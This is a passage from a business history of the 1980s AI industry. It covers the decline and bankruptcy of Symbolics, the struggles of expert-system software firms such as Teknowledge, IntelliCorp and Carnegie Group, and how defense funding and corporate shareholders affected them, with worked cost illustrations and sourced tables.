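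The investors had tried to save money on development, but they may have chosen the wrong projects to cut back. According to Graylin and colleagues, the investors made Symbolics delay or cut work on a single-chip processor. They also stopped a project with Intel that would have let customers run finished Lisp programs on cheap computers with Intel's 386 chip. Noftsker thought this project essential, but the company had missed so many deadlines that the board wanted cuts. Both projects would have helped Symbolics compete on price. Its new generation of machines came out about two years late. If workstations doubled in price-performance every two years, as in the example in the previous section, that delay alone would have halved the machines' advantage.

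### Resignations, a short recovery and bankruptcy

In December 1986 the board hired Brian Sear, a former executive at a test equipment maker, to run operations. Sear cut costs, including research. He wanted to sell Symbolics' software separately from its hardware and to market as broadly as Sun did. Noftsker wanted to concentrate on expensive machines for specialists, and the engineers sided with him. They brought the dispute to the board in January 1988, and both men left their jobs.

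Phillips says that Sear and Noftsker decided to resign, but Graylin and colleagues say that the board forced them out. Tech Monitor reported at the time that Sear had resigned from all his posts and that Noftsker was staying on as non-executive chairman. Noftsker probably did not keep that post for long, because a Boston Globe headline from that May, listed by Graylin and colleagues, announced a new chairman and a new chief executive.

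The new chief executive, Jay Wurts, cut the workforce to 450 and moved the company to Burlington, presumably into space it was already paying for. Phillips says Symbolics then became profitable again, but gives no amounts. Weinreb, relying on the financial charts in the student paper, says it lost money through 1989, so the first profitable year was probably 1990 at the earliest. In 1991 the board appointed Kenneth Tarpey, who sold parts of the company and concentrated on software. Symbolics also began to rewrite its Lisp products in C++. But it was still losing money on its leases, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 1993, on the 28th according to Phillips and the 27th according to the court papers.

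Symbolics (1996) attached those papers to a report it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They describe a search for new capital and talks with at least fifteen possible buyers. In August 1995, Princeton Capital Finance bought nearly all of Symbolics' assets for about $535,000. That was a sixth of what GigaMos had paid for LMI's assets eight years earlier, although Symbolics had been several times larger than LMI.

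By January 1996 the company had about $777,000 in cash. It owed $705,000 in bankruptcy costs, mostly lawyers' fees, and $294,000 in wages and taxes that had legal priority. Its other unsecured creditors claimed $11.7 million. When the judge closed the case that May, he put the wages and taxes first and left the rest for the lawyers and other bankruptcy costs. The other unsecured creditors and the shareholders got nothing.

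### Could better management have saved Symbolics?

Graylin and colleagues attributed Symbolics' failure to its management. Former staff gave the researchers incompatible descriptions of the company's purpose. Noftsker said it had always been a workstation company and never an AI company, but its 1985 annual report described its business as computers for AI. The research department largely set its own agenda, developed its own monitors and laser printers, and consulted the sales staff only after designing a product. Moon, the hardware engineer, admitted that the company had wasted a lot of time on early versions of things that others soon made better and more cheaply.

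This evidence is fairly good, because people like Moon and Weinreb were criticising work they had taken part in. Weinreb says colleagues treated anyone who doubted the need for special Lisp hardware as an outsider who "just didn't get it". But most of the witnesses spoke a decade or more later, and some were still arguing with one another. For instance, Sear said that the founders neglected existing customers, and Weinreb flatly disagrees. The weaknesses can explain why Symbolics reacted badly to the downturn, but they don't explain its timing, because they date from the company's best years.

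Knight, who designed much of the original machine, accepts most of the criticism. He told Phillips that Symbolics never had better than mediocre management and marketing, but he thought the company would probably have struggled even with good managers, because of competition from Sun and the decline in government funding. Patrick Winston, who directed the MIT laboratory, said Symbolics was doomed from the start because it ignored customers who wanted only to run finished AI programs. That is a little unfair, since the company did look for firms to build such programs on its machines, though it found only the maker of ICAD.

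What happened to other Lisp machine makers gives some support to Knight's view. Texas Instruments had experienced managers and its own factories, and it was the first to put a Lisp chip in a Macintosh, but both it and Xerox gave up Lisp machines. LMI offered Unix early and failed before any of them. Good management at Symbolics probably would not have saved a product that all of its competitors had to abandon.

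The leases probably hastened the bankruptcy, but they were also too small an expense to have caused the decline. If the Burlington lease cost as much as the one near Los Angeles, the two together came to $4.6 million a year. Annual product sales fell by ten times that amount between fiscal 1986 and 1988. Profit fell by less than sales, because Symbolics also spent less on parts and labour. But even if the company kept only 40 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, half of what Moon remembers as normal for the industry in its good years, the drop in sales reduced its annual profit by $18 million, four times the rent.

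Financing mainly affected how long each firm lasted. Phillips writes that LMI eventually took at least as much venture capital as Symbolics, but her own figures are $40 million for LMI and over $70 million for Symbolics, though the larger number may include the public share sale. Symbolics also generated more revenue from its capital. Its revenue peaked at $114 million a year, while LMI's Lisp machine sales in 1986 were about $26 million. Early capital let Symbolics develop a new machine while LMI was still building the old one by hand, and it kept Symbolics going for almost six years longer. It also paid for Symbolics to grow much too large for the 1988 market.

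Better managers might still have saved a much smaller Symbolics. Graylin and colleagues think the company could have survived by selling its software without a Lisp machine. Many customers wanted to buy it that way between 1986 and 1988, but Symbolics did not switch completely to software until 1993. But the market was small. At Symbolics' fiscal 1988 revenue of roughly $115,000 per employee, Lucid's peak revenue of no more than $5 million would have supported about 43 people. Symbolics had better programming tools than most and a large base of existing customers, so it might have kept a few times that number, but far fewer than 940.

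In 1999 Phillips found a small company still looking for a niche for the Symbolics software. By then the software ran on an ordinary DEC processor about as fast as it ever had on a Lisp machine.

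## Why expert-system software firms could not live on their products

If Symbolics had sold only software, it would not have needed its chip designers or much of its rented space. But firms that had sold only software from the start did not do much better, although they needed no factories and some still had plenty of cash when they began laying people off. Their main difficulty was that a shell was often of little use until engineers had spent months working on it. Copying the software cost the vendors almost nothing, but they had to supply much of the labour themselves, and they could earn more from labour only by hiring more people.

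### What a shell left undone

Besides supplying the rules, a company that bought a shell had to test them together and connect the program to its own data.

Testing an expert system was harder than the sales material suggested, because a new rule could interfere with existing ones, even though in principle a knowledge engineer could add rules one at a time and let the inference engine choose among them. Suppose one rule adds a power supply to any cabinet that has too little power, and another removes the last item added to any cabinet that is too full. If a full cabinet has too little power, the system will add and remove a power supply forever.

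Software Memories' *AI memories*, by a former industry analyst, lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules among the main reasons the business failed. A reader who had helped DEC bring XCON into regular use replied that new rules kept sending it into loops, and that finding the cause took hours. To control the loops, the programmers made the rules depend on a counter that forced them to run in a fixed order, which lost much of the advantage of an inference engine.

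The program also needed the customer's data. A credit-approval system, for example, had to look up payment records, which large companies kept in mainframe databases. Phillips says that customers' computer departments often had to write the links themselves, which required scarce and expensive Lisp programmers. She concludes that companies put very few of the decade's expert systems into regular use.

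In 2018 the Computer History Museum recorded the Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting, a discussion among founders and customers of the expert-system firms. Herbert Schorr, who had promoted AI inside IBM, recalled that vendors all offered him software for Lisp machines, but his programmers knew COBOL, the usual language for business software.

Vendors' engineers did much of the work of building customers' expert systems. IntelliCorp tried to teach customers to build their own, and charged three times the industry average for the training. But according to Phillips, IntelliCorp's engineers built or closely helped with most of the successful systems that used its shell, KEE. Peter Friedland, one of the firm's founders, told the museum meeting that a sensible customer would not have bought the package without consulting services. IntelliCorp eventually earned more from services than from sales of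 KEE.

### How consulting changes the arithmetic

The firms in this example are hypothetical. A product firm spends $6 million a year developing and selling a shell, however many copies it sells, plus 10% of the price of each copy on delivery and support. A consulting firm has no fixed costs. Each engineer costs it $100,000 a year and brings in $125,000, so it keeps 20% of its income. A mixed firm has the same fixed costs as the product firm but gets half its income from consulting. The table gives yearly profits in millions of dollars.

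| Yearly income | Product firm | Consulting firm | Mixed firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.5 | 1 | −3.25 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 5 |

To grow from $10 million to $20 million in revenue, the consulting firm has to hire 80 more engineers, and its profit doubles. The product firm's profit quadruples with hardly any hiring. At $10 million, the mixed firm keeps $4.5 million from its shells and $1 million from consulting, which is not enough to cover its $6 million in fixed costs. It breaks even at about $10.9 million in revenue, while the product firm needs only $6.7 million.

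A software firm can sell consulting and still succeed. Friedland compared KEE to the business software of Oracle and SAP, whose customers also pay for advice. But those companies sold enough licences to cover development costs many times over. An expert-system firm that sold few licences could report growing consulting revenue but be unable to pay for developing its product.

The firms could have stopped selling expert-system shells and made a modest living as consultants. But Phillips says that their venture capitalists pressed them for more products because software cost so little to copy.

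### Teknowledge's shells and its consultants

Teknowledge began with consulting and training. Its courses ranged from a one-day briefing for executives to a six-month program that had 24 people at its peak. Denny Brown, who joined in 1982, told the museum meeting that management soon wanted a shell to sell. In 1984 the company released M.1 for personal computers. A more powerful shell, S.1, descended from Stanford's EMYCIN and ran on workstations. The two were incompatible, so a customer who outgrew M.1 had to rewrite its system for S.1.

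Teknowledge hired several salespeople straight from business school. They demonstrated M.1 with the Wine Advisor, which chose a wine to go with a meal. Software Memories, written by an analyst who helped Teknowledge raise money, recalls that the Wine Advisor had about 40 rules. When the analyst suggested a more serious demonstration, Teknowledge said it lacked the resources. In hindsight, this was a warning about how hard the technology was to use.

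In the second half of 1985, according to Phillips, services brought in half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter. Yet when the company went public in March 1986, investors paid $13 a share, or 81 times its annualised operating earnings of 16 cents a share. For that price to equal a more ordinary 15 times earnings, earnings had to grow 5.4-fold. At a constant profit per employee, a consulting firm with 200 people, as Teknowledge had in late 1987, would need almost 1,100 to increase its earnings that much. So the share price made sense only if shells were going to sell in large numbers.

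At the end of 1985, Teknowledge announced that it would stop supporting Lisp and Prolog, another AI language, and work in C instead. Phillips calls it the first major expert-system firm to make this change, but in another chapter she lists it among the firms that left Lisp too late. The dated announcement is better evidence than the list, so leaving Lisp early was not enough to save Teknowledge's product business.

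Two undated Tech Monitor reports cover Teknowledge's decline, and their accounting periods suggest they were written in mid-1987 and early 1988. According to the earlier report, Teknowledge expected to lose about $2.9 million in the quarter to June 30, on revenue of $5.1 million. It expected a similar loss for the whole year, on sales of about $20.5 million, so it must have roughly broken even in the first three quarters. Software sales had been lower than expected, marketing costs had been higher, and the company had written off $1.1 million of hardware and past software development. It was still going ahead with Copernicus, a new family of products for mainstream users in large companies.

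In the quarter covered by the later Tech Monitor report, probably October to December 1987, Teknowledge lost $6.7 million, including reorganisation costs, on sales of $3.8 million, down 31%. It cut 60 of its 200 jobs and closed its direct sales operation, leaving other companies to sell its shells under licence. Because of competition from cheap shells, it planned to charge only 35% of the intended price for Copernicus. At that quarter's rate, annual sales were $76,000 per employee before the cuts, less than the cost of an engineer in the illustration above.

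Unlike LMI and Symbolics, Teknowledge was not short of money. It had no debt and $34 million in working capital (short-term assets minus short-term liabilities). But it had no product worth spending the money on, and had decided to concentrate on services and finished applications. It had also just fired Barry Plotkin, the head of its custom systems group. Brown, who worked for Plotkin and followed him to a new company, told the museum meeting that this crippled the group. He is not a neutral witness, but he also remembers custom systems as the company's biggest source of income, so the firing was certainly badly timed for a company turning to services.

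Phillips reports that Teknowledge lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million. A new chief executive sold its federal contracting division for $1.5 million, and Teknowledge then merged with American Cimflex around the end of the year. According to Brown, Cimflex wanted to go public when the market for new shares was poor, and Teknowledge offered it a stock-market listing and cash. Cimflex took a majority of the merged company, which kept losing money. In 1993 Frederick Hayes-Roth, one of Teknowledge's founders, took over and brought back the old name. The company was profitable by the end of 1994, but it survived mainly as a DARPA contractor, so its recovery is weak evidence that the shell business was viable.

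### Cheap shells for small problems

Edward Feigenbaum, a co-founder of both Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, blames their troubles on hubris. He told the museum meeting that the early firms had thought their software was much harder to copy than it was. Teknowledge spent a million dollars developing a shell when it could have licensed EMYCIN from Stanford. Then a $99 program for personal computers did the same thing.

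This was presumably VP-Expert, from Paperback Software. Phillips also gives its price as $99, while Cutter Information Corp.'s newsletter lists it at $249, often heavily discounted in shops. Either price was a small fraction of the $12,000 that Teknowledge had asked for M.1.

Feigenbaum thinks personal computers were good enough because expert systems depend more on knowledge than on computing power. Good rules eliminate most of the possible answers, so the program has little left to search. At Du Pont, Ed Mahler bought the cheapest shells for personal computers and taught the company's chemists to write rules without knowledge engineers.

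Du Pont succeeded without the vendors' engineers, but its chemists were solving smaller problems than the customers who needed that help. Paul Harmon, the editor of the Cutter newsletter, came to Teknowledge from corporate training. He told the museum meeting that trainers wanted to turn checklists into programs of 10 or 20 rules, and that the experts in the field thought such small tools absurd. A chemist can check 20 rules by hand, and a checklist may not need a database.

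Expensive shells therefore lost customers with small problems, because a cheap shell was enough for them. They also lost customers with large problems, who needed skilled engineers more than any particular shell and could eventually hire their own. Friedland says IntelliCorp lost business to companies that had first come to it for help.

The makers of cheap shells did not earn much either. Harmon reported in January 1990 that VP-Expert, the best-selling shell, had sold about 60,000 copies, twice as many as a year earlier, and that a large portion had gone to schools. If 30,000 of those copies sold in 1989, they would have brought in about $7.5 million at $249 each. But Harmon estimated that all small shells together earned only $6.5 million that year, down from $11 million in 1988. Teknowledge sued VP-Expert's publisher, Paperback Software, over similarities between their products. Lotus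 also sued Paperback over a spreadsheet program, and the company eventually shut down.

### IntelliCorp moves from genes to expert systems and out again

IntelliCorp started in 1980 as IntelliGenetics, which gave researchers access to programs for analysing DNA on a shared computer. The market was small, so at the end of 1983 the company introduced KEE, which it had written in Lisp for Symbolics and Xerox machines.

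In December 1983 it also sold shares to the public. Phillips says the offering raised $9 million. Friedland, who brought company documents to the museum meeting, says it raised about $7 million and that the prospectus was almost entirely about biology. Two years later, the prospectus for a second offering was almost entirely about expert systems. The company raised a little over $22 million by selling about a quarter of its shares, which valued the company at roughly $90 million. Its revenue had grown from just over $2 million in 1984 to about $9 million in 1985. In 1986 it sold 60% of the genetics business to the oil company Amoco for $4 million.

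Feigenbaum regrets that IntelliCorp did not use its cash to enter other businesses. Its founders were AI specialists and biologists, and they never considered it. He contrasts IntelliCorp with Symantec, which the AI researcher Gary Hendrix founded in 1982. Symantec's program Q&A combined a small database with a word processor and let people ask questions in English. Symantec sold it in boxes through distributors and never dealt with users directly. Q&A paid for the company's expansion into other kinds of software, and Symantec eventually left AI.

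IntelliCorp worked to make KEE less dependent on Lisp machines. From 1985, customers could develop a system on a Lisp machine and run it on a DEC VAX. In 1986 they could also use KEE programs from personal computers connected to a larger machine. Links to mainstream databases came in 1987, more than three years after KEE itself. A version for personal computers followed in 1988, but it needed ten megabytes of memory, which few such machines had. IntelliCorp also had to keep up with the different versions of Unix. This work added to the product's fixed cost, and customers still needed consulting.

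IntelliCorp, like the rest of the Gang of Four, lost money and cut staff in the slump of 1987 and 1988 that Ovum described, but it recovered sooner than Teknowledge. It had the best-selling Lisp-based shell, and in 1989 its revenue was $22 million, about as high as it ever got. It earned almost $1 million that year, a margin of less than 5%. That was much less than either firm earns in the illustration, where $20 million of revenue yields $4 million for a consulting firm and $12 million for a product firm.

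It was the company's last profitable year, according to Phillips. In 1990 IntelliCorp bought the maker of Kappa, a tool for object-oriented programming, which builds software from units that combine data with the procedures for handling it. The analyst at Software Memories thinks object-oriented programming suited IntelliCorp's technology better than expert systems did. But the change upset the company's Lisp programmers and confused its customers, who stopped buying.

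In August 1991, IntelliCorp's chief executive, Tom Kehler, arranged to sell the company to the software firm KnowledgeWare for $34 million, only slightly more than the company had raised in its two share offerings. In November, KnowledgeWare announced an unexpected quarterly loss, and the sale fell through. Kehler lost the board's support and stepped down. His successor left the following October, and the finance chief, Kenneth Haas, took over. IntelliCorp concentrated on Kappa, and by 1999 it was developing enterprise resource planning software, which companies use to manage orders, stock, accounts and the like. Its founders think it closed in 2001 or 2002.

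### Shells for computers that customers already had

Aion and AICorp sold shells for IBM mainframes. Harmon told the museum meeting that at first they had this market to themselves. Aion's two founders, who had each spent 23 years at IBM, released their shell for personal computers in 1985 and for mainframes in August 1986. AICorp, the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, already sold Intellect, a program for querying mainframe databases in English. It added a shell called KBMS in 1988, after four large companies had helped pay for its development and commented on it.

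An expert system on a mainframe could be used by many employees at once and was close to the company's data. MIS departments, which ran companies' computers, were also more willing to accept mainframe systems. Customers typically bought one or a few mainframe licences and many copies for personal computers, so that programmers could write and test a system before the company paid for wider use. To Harmon's surprise, these purchases made Aion the leading seller of mid-priced shells for smaller computers in 1989. Even instructors at Texas Instruments switched to teaching their colleagues Aion's shell, although the company had its own.

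Neuron Data wrote its shell, Nexpert, in C and sold it first for the Macintosh, then for personal computers and workstations. Nexpert cost about $2,500 and had a graphical display like those on much more expensive machines. Co-founder Alain Rappaport told the museum meeting that the company started with about $250,000 of venture capital and was soon profitable. By contrast, Teknowledge had raised $17 million and IntelliCorp $29 million by 1986. Neuron Data kept services to a minimum because it did not think it understood any customer's field better than the customer did.

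So a company could live mainly on a shell, at least if its costs were low. The US government's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network used Nexpert to detect money laundering, so Phillips is too sweeping in writing that people built "cool" applications with it but never put any of them to use.

Mainframe shells brought in less money than the enthusiasm for them suggests. Early in 1990, Aion had 185 employees and AICorp 125. The Cutter newsletter estimated that all vendors together earned about $22 million from mainframe shells in 1989, or $71,000 for each employee of these two companies. Both had other income, but they shared the $22 million with competitors. AICorp raised $21.4 million from the public in June 1990, and in 1992 it merged with Aion to form Trinzic. Trinzic moved into data warehousing (collecting a company's records in one place for analysis), and Platinum Technology took it over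 in 1995. Burton Grad, who moderated the museum meeting, gave the price as $240 million, about seven times what KnowledgeWare had offered for IntelliCorp.

### Paul Harmon's forecast for 1990

The January 1990 issue of Harmon's newsletter breaks down American vendors' income, in millions of dollars, by type of tool. Most of these tools are shells.

| Type of tool | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 (projected) |
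|---|---|---|---|
| Small, for personal computers | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Mainframe | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| Lisp-based | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| For one type of problem | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| All tools | 67.5 | 80.5 | 108.5 |
| Vendors' consulting | 20.3 | 24.2 | 32.6 |
| Total as printed | 87.8 | 104.7 | 131.1 |
| Correct total | 87.8 | 104.7 | 141.1 |

The printed total for 1990 is $10 million too low. With the correct total, Harmon's forecast was for growth of 35% in a year, not 25%.

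The table gives $23.5 million for mid-sized tools in 1989, but the newsletter's text gives that figure for 1988 and $30 million for 1989. Somebody may have entered this row of the table a column too late. If the text is right, vendors' income from tools in 1989 was $87 million.

Mainframe tools account for $11 million of the table's $13 million increase in tool income between 1988 and 1989. Income from Lisp-based tools also seems to have grown, although Harmon described their vendors as in trouble. But in 1989 he moved GoldWorks and Gensym's G2 from other categories into the Lisp category, so sales of the older Lisp shells may well have fallen.

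The table's consulting figure is probably too low. It is 30% of tool income, and using the 35% to 40% recommended in the text would add $4 million to $8 million in 1989. Harmon named Aion and Neuron Data as exceptions that did little consulting.

Harmon declared the AI winter over because customers had found that expert systems worked and were choosing standard tools for whole companies, while the weaker vendors were disappearing. He expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better than 1990. He had worked at Teknowledge and helped vendors develop training courses, but he held no shares in the expert-system firms at the time. His forecasting record gave more reason for caution than his industry ties did. By his own estimates, vendors sold about 4,500 mid-sized tools in 1989 against his forecast of 7,000, 237 mainframe tools against 400, and 970 Lisp-based tools against 1,100.

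He was right about several of the weaker firms, predicting that IntelliCorp would have to shrink and would bring out a product in C, and that Gold Hill would shrink further. Demand also kept growing, but if his total for 1988 is comparable with the Commerce Department's for 1993, vendors' revenue rose by only about 18% a year. Many of the surviving vendors did not have the prosperous years he promised, and the large public ones in the department's study together lost money.

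Syntelligence, which sold expert systems for judging commercial loans and insurance risks, seemed well placed in January 1990. Its systems ran on ordinary IBM mainframes and came with much of the knowledge already in them, and customers paid $1 million to $3 million for a first licence. Peter Hart, a co-founder, told the museum meeting that the company was profitable by the late 1980s. In January 1990 it had enough cash to last a year without a sale, but it sold nothing over the next year. A recession had hit banks and insurers especially hard, and their senior executives had to approve every purchase and refused anything the business could do without. Hart closed the company in early 1991.

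## Dependence on a few large customers and on defense money

Syntelligence depended on two industries, but some vendors depended on just a few customers. In 1985 Sperry agreed to pay IntelliCorp $4 million, equal to nearly half of IntelliCorp's revenue that year, for the right to sell KEE. Phillips says Sperry was working with Northwest Orient Airlines on a KEE system to get the highest possible price for each seat. During the work, the airline merged with Republic Airlines and dropped the project as a distraction, a decision that better software would probably not have changed.

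Besides single large accounts, vendors depended on defense contracts and on corporations that were both their shareholders and their customers.

### How defense money reached the vendors

In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a program on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. It wanted an assistant for fighter pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a system to help the Navy manage battles. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a National Academies history of federal funding, reports that about 60% of the money went to industry. Of the 30 main contractors for software and AI, more than 20 were established defense companies.

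AI vendors also got some contracts of their own. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped paying for before it was finished, reports contracts of $1.3 million for IntelliCorp and $1.8 million for Teknowledge, each to develop a general expert-system shell. IntelliCorp got another $2.8 million for 1985 to 1989, or $560,000 a year, which was less than 3% of its revenue in its best years. DARPA also bought computers for its research contractors, but Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* puts this spending at a little over $15 million between 1984 and 1992, about 15% of Symbolics' product sales in fiscal 1986 alone.

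Vendors probably received most of their defense money through other contractors. An aerospace company that won a Strategic Computing contract needed AI staff, who needed Lisp machines, shells and training. Feigenbaum told the museum meeting that AI firms with DARPA contracts had to work with companies like Boeing and Lockheed and share their knowledge with them. IntelliCorp's contract required it to help other contractors use its software.

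It is unclear how much the aerospace companies spent on AI products. Phillips writes that Strategic Computing gave them $700 million to become expert in AI, but this seems too high. According to the National Academies' figures, the program added $435 million to federal AI research from 1984 to 1988. If industry got 60% of that, it received about $260 million, much of which must have gone to salaries.

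The early orders still misled the vendors. Inference launched its shell, ART, in 1984 and within months was selling $1 million of it a month, partly to the federal government. Brad Allen, who helped write ART, told the museum meeting that government money had given the first expert-system firms an "extremely skewed image" of their market. The buyers were organisations trying out a new technology, and many then decided that it was too expensive or that they would build their own systems.

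### When DARPA's spending fell

Phillips says that many AI firms got into trouble early in 1987, when the government became less interested in funding their projects. But DARPA's total spending on AI research did not fall that year. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from the National Academies' tables, some by addition or subtraction.

| Year | DARPA, basic research | DARPA, applied research | DARPA, total | Strategic Computing's AI work | All federal agencies |
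|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 56 | 77.6 | 49 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 34.1 | 78 | 112.1 | 63 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 41 | 138 | 179 | 116 | 252 |
| 1987 | 44 | 135.5 | 179.5 | 92 | 257 |
| 1988 | 36 | 151 | 187 | 115 | 274 |

DARPA's Strategic Computing program cut its AI spending by a fifth in 1987, but the agency spent more on AI elsewhere. Funding for basic research fell by 18% in 1988, while funding for applied research rose. The National Academies warn that the budget categories are somewhat arbitrary, so the totals are more reliable than the figures for each category.

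Even level spending can hurt companies that sell equipment, because customers need new equipment mainly when they are hiring. If DARPA's contractors owned one Lisp machine for every $200,000 of DARPA's yearly AI spending, they would need about 560 machines in 1985, 895 in 1986 and 898 in 1987. They would buy 335 machines in 1986 but only three in 1987, even though DARPA was spending slightly more than before. The real drop would have been much smaller, since contractors also replace old machines. But the timing is consistent with this effect, since the government's 1987 budget year began in October 1986, about when Symbolics stopped growing.

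DARPA's own computer purchases shrank substantially during a budget crisis in 1987 and 1988. By the time purchases recovered, according to the Good Science Project, researchers had begun to want parallel computers, which use many processors at once.

Clear cuts came after 1988, but the figures are less complete. In its *Amended FY 1988/1989 Biennial Budget RDT&E Descriptive Summary*, DARPA apparently lowered its planned research spending for 1989 from $935 million to $786 million, or 16%. This covers all of its research, so AI may have been cut by more or less than 16%. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history, reports that DARPA's funding for expert systems rose from $3.6 million to $5.2 million between 1986 and 1988, then fell to $3 million in 1989 and 1990. These figures must cover a narrow budget line, since DARPA's AI funding in 1988 was $187 million. Between 1991 and 1996,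 the budget that included DARPA's basic AI research fell from $35 million a year to $22 million.

The *Critical Technology Assessment* estimates that federal agencies together spent about $150 million a year on AI research between 1989 and 1994. That would be a 45% drop from 1988, but the two sources probably count different things. Many vendors in the Commerce Department's survey said their defense sales had already declined, some sharply. Others expected little effect.

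Defense cuts therefore came too late to have started the slump, although the end of rapid growth in defense spending may have contributed to it. The cuts better explain why some vendors had trouble recovering in the early 1990s.

Advanced Decision Systems, a California firm founded in 1979, shows that a company that planned for defense work could do fairly well on it. Its five founders put in $10,000 each and took no outside investment. They built custom systems for the military, such as one that identified ships from blurred radar images, and customers paid for the development. Brian McCune, one of the founders, told the museum meeting that revenue peaked at a little over $20 million a year. The consulting firm Booz Allen and Hamilton bought the company in 1991 for about $10 million. McCune thinks it would have been worth $20 million two years earlier, so the slump halved the founders' gains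 but did not bankrupt them.

### Shareholders who were also customers

Three of the Gang of Four sold shares to large corporations that also wanted expert systems for themselves. Phillips gives these amounts.

| Vendor | Investor | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | General Motors | $3 million for 11% in 1984, later raised to $4.1 million |
| Teknowledge | Procter & Gamble | $4 million |
| Teknowledge | FMC, a machinery and chemicals maker | $3.2 million |
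| Teknowledge | NYNEX, a telephone company | $3 million |
| Carnegie Group | DEC | $2 million for 10% in 1984 |
| Carnegie Group | Ford | $6.5 million |
| Carnegie Group | Texas Instruments | $5 million |
| Carnegie Group | Boeing | $1.6 million |
| Carnegie Group | US West, a telephone company | not disclosed |
| Inference | Lockheed | $6 million by 1986 |
| Inference | Ford | about $14 million in 1985, including contracts |

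Some of these sums combine investment with payment for work. Phillips also says that Ford put about $14 million into Carnegie Group, more than twice the figure in the table. The larger figure probably includes development contracts, as it does for Inference. Inference had raised only $15 million from all its investors by 1986, so much of the $14 million it received from Ford must have been payment for work.

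For a young vendor, such a deal brought cash, a first customer and a famous name. But a corporation with a small stake has little reason to care whether the vendor develops a general product. Suppose it owns 10% of a vendor and wants custom work that would save it $1 million. If the work delays the general product and makes the vendor worth $2 million less, the corporation loses only $200,000 as a shareholder. It is $800,000 better off before paying for the work, while the other shareholders lose $1.8 million. The vendor could make up the loss by charging at least $2 million more than the work costs, but the corporation would not pay that much to save $1 million.

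General Motors got useful work out of Teknowledge. The carmaker's finance arm lent money to dealers and had only two people who were good at spotting fraud or mismanagement in the dealers' books. Teknowledge built an expert system to do this. Denny Brown told the museum meeting that a dealer's bankruptcy cost General Motors $8 million shortly before testing began. When the team ran the unfinished program on that dealer's old accounts, it detected the problem in records from about a year before the bankruptcy. This was a test on a known case, and Brown worked for Teknowledge, but even one such success could be worth more to General Motors than the $4.1 million it had invested. Teknowledge's other shareholders gained only from what the company earned on the contract.

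### Carnegie Group

Carnegie Group relied on corporate shareholders more than the others did. Its co-founder Mark Fox told the museum meeting that the four founders were only casually considering starting a company when DEC offered them a contract worth one or two million dollars, plus $1 million in equipment in return for shares. DEC would not sign without a business plan, so they then had to write one. When Fox mentioned the deal on visits to Ford, Boeing and Texas Instruments, they asked to invest too. Each bought shares and guaranteed the company a certain amount of project work.

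The company soon had millions of dollars' worth of orders but no product. Its customers wanted systems for manufacturing, logistics, electronics and aerospace, and many mainly wanted to find out what AI could do for them. The company developed some general products, including a shell called Knowledge Craft and a tool for building programs that understand English, but custom work still brought in 90% of its revenue in 1986.

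The company also ran short of money despite its orders. Fox says he had to fire the chief executive, Larry Geisel, for spending too much, but Phillips says Geisel resigned in 1987. Fox ran the company until it hired Dennis Yablonsky, a former software executive, and he brought in US West as a new investor. He remembers making the company profitable within about nine months, but Phillips, who used a Harvard case study, says it had never reported a profit by 1989. Both accounts could be true, since the company may have had a few profitable months but no profitable year.

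By then Carnegie Group's partners wanted different things. DEC wanted advanced tools, while most of the others wanted finished applications. Ford and US West planned to use the software themselves, while DEC and Texas Instruments wanted to sell it. In 1990 Carnegie Group tried to solve the problem by getting these four to develop one technology together. The result was ROCK, a product for storing and processing complex knowledge. Custom work fell to 70% of revenue, but ROCK did not turn Carnegie Group into a product company.

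The shareholders were only partly to blame for the lack of focus. Fox points out that the founders themselves worked on different subjects: expert systems, planning, natural language and speech. They might well have started several product lines even without Ford or DEC.

By 1991 outside investors owned 55% of Carnegie Group's shares. The next year, the company had 175 employees and had made a profit for eight quarters. Then it lost its defense business, which was 40% of its revenue, and laid off a fifth of its staff. That cut alone was too small to make up for the loss. If a firm with revenue of $10 million and costs of $9.5 million lost 40% of its revenue, it would have $6 million in revenue. Cutting all its costs by a fifth would still leave it losing $1.6 million a year, and it would need to cut them by 37% to break even. Carnegie Group must have found other work fairly soon, because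 it was growing again by 1994.

Carnegie Group raised $11.1 million by going public in 1995. In 1996 it lost 30% of its revenue when a telecommunications customer cancelled a contract. Phillips does not name the customer, but it could have been US West. If so, US West cancelled even though it owned shares in Carnegie Group.

Having more customers would have made such losses less likely. Suppose each customer has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. A firm with ten equal customers has a 1.3% chance of losing 40% or more of its revenue in a year. A firm that gets 40% of its revenue from one customer has at least a 10% chance of such a loss, and a 41% chance of losing that customer within five years. A vendor to ten defense contractors faces more risk than the 1.3% figure implies, because all ten may depend on the same government budget.

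The share price fell from $8 at the public offering to as low as $1.75. In 1998 the British firm Logica bought the company, which had about 300 employees. Phillips gives the price as $35 million, while Fox remembers about $15 million. Phillips's figure is more likely to be right, because she wrote a year after the sale and Fox spoke twenty years after it. Fox says revenue was over $30 million and blames the low sale price on the company being "all over the place".

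### Did Inference survive because it had less defense work?

Without ties to the big university laboratories, Inference found it hard to get DARPA contracts. Phillips thinks this helped it in the end, because it had to find private customers and depended less on DARPA when the money dried up.

Inference's best-known customer was American Express. In 1986 Inference won a contract to build the Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system that helped staff decide whether to approve unusual credit-card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. The finished program ran on a Symbolics Lisp machine and needed a fair amount of consulting. Phillips reports that savings in staff time alone gave American Express a return of 45% to 67% a year on its investment.

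But Inference did a good deal of government work too. Its first customer was NASA, which later wrote CLIPS, its own replacement for ART. Inference also worked on DARPA's assistant for fighter pilots and on two systems for the Air Force. It probably had a smaller share of defense work than its competitors, but neither Phillips nor Allen says how much smaller.

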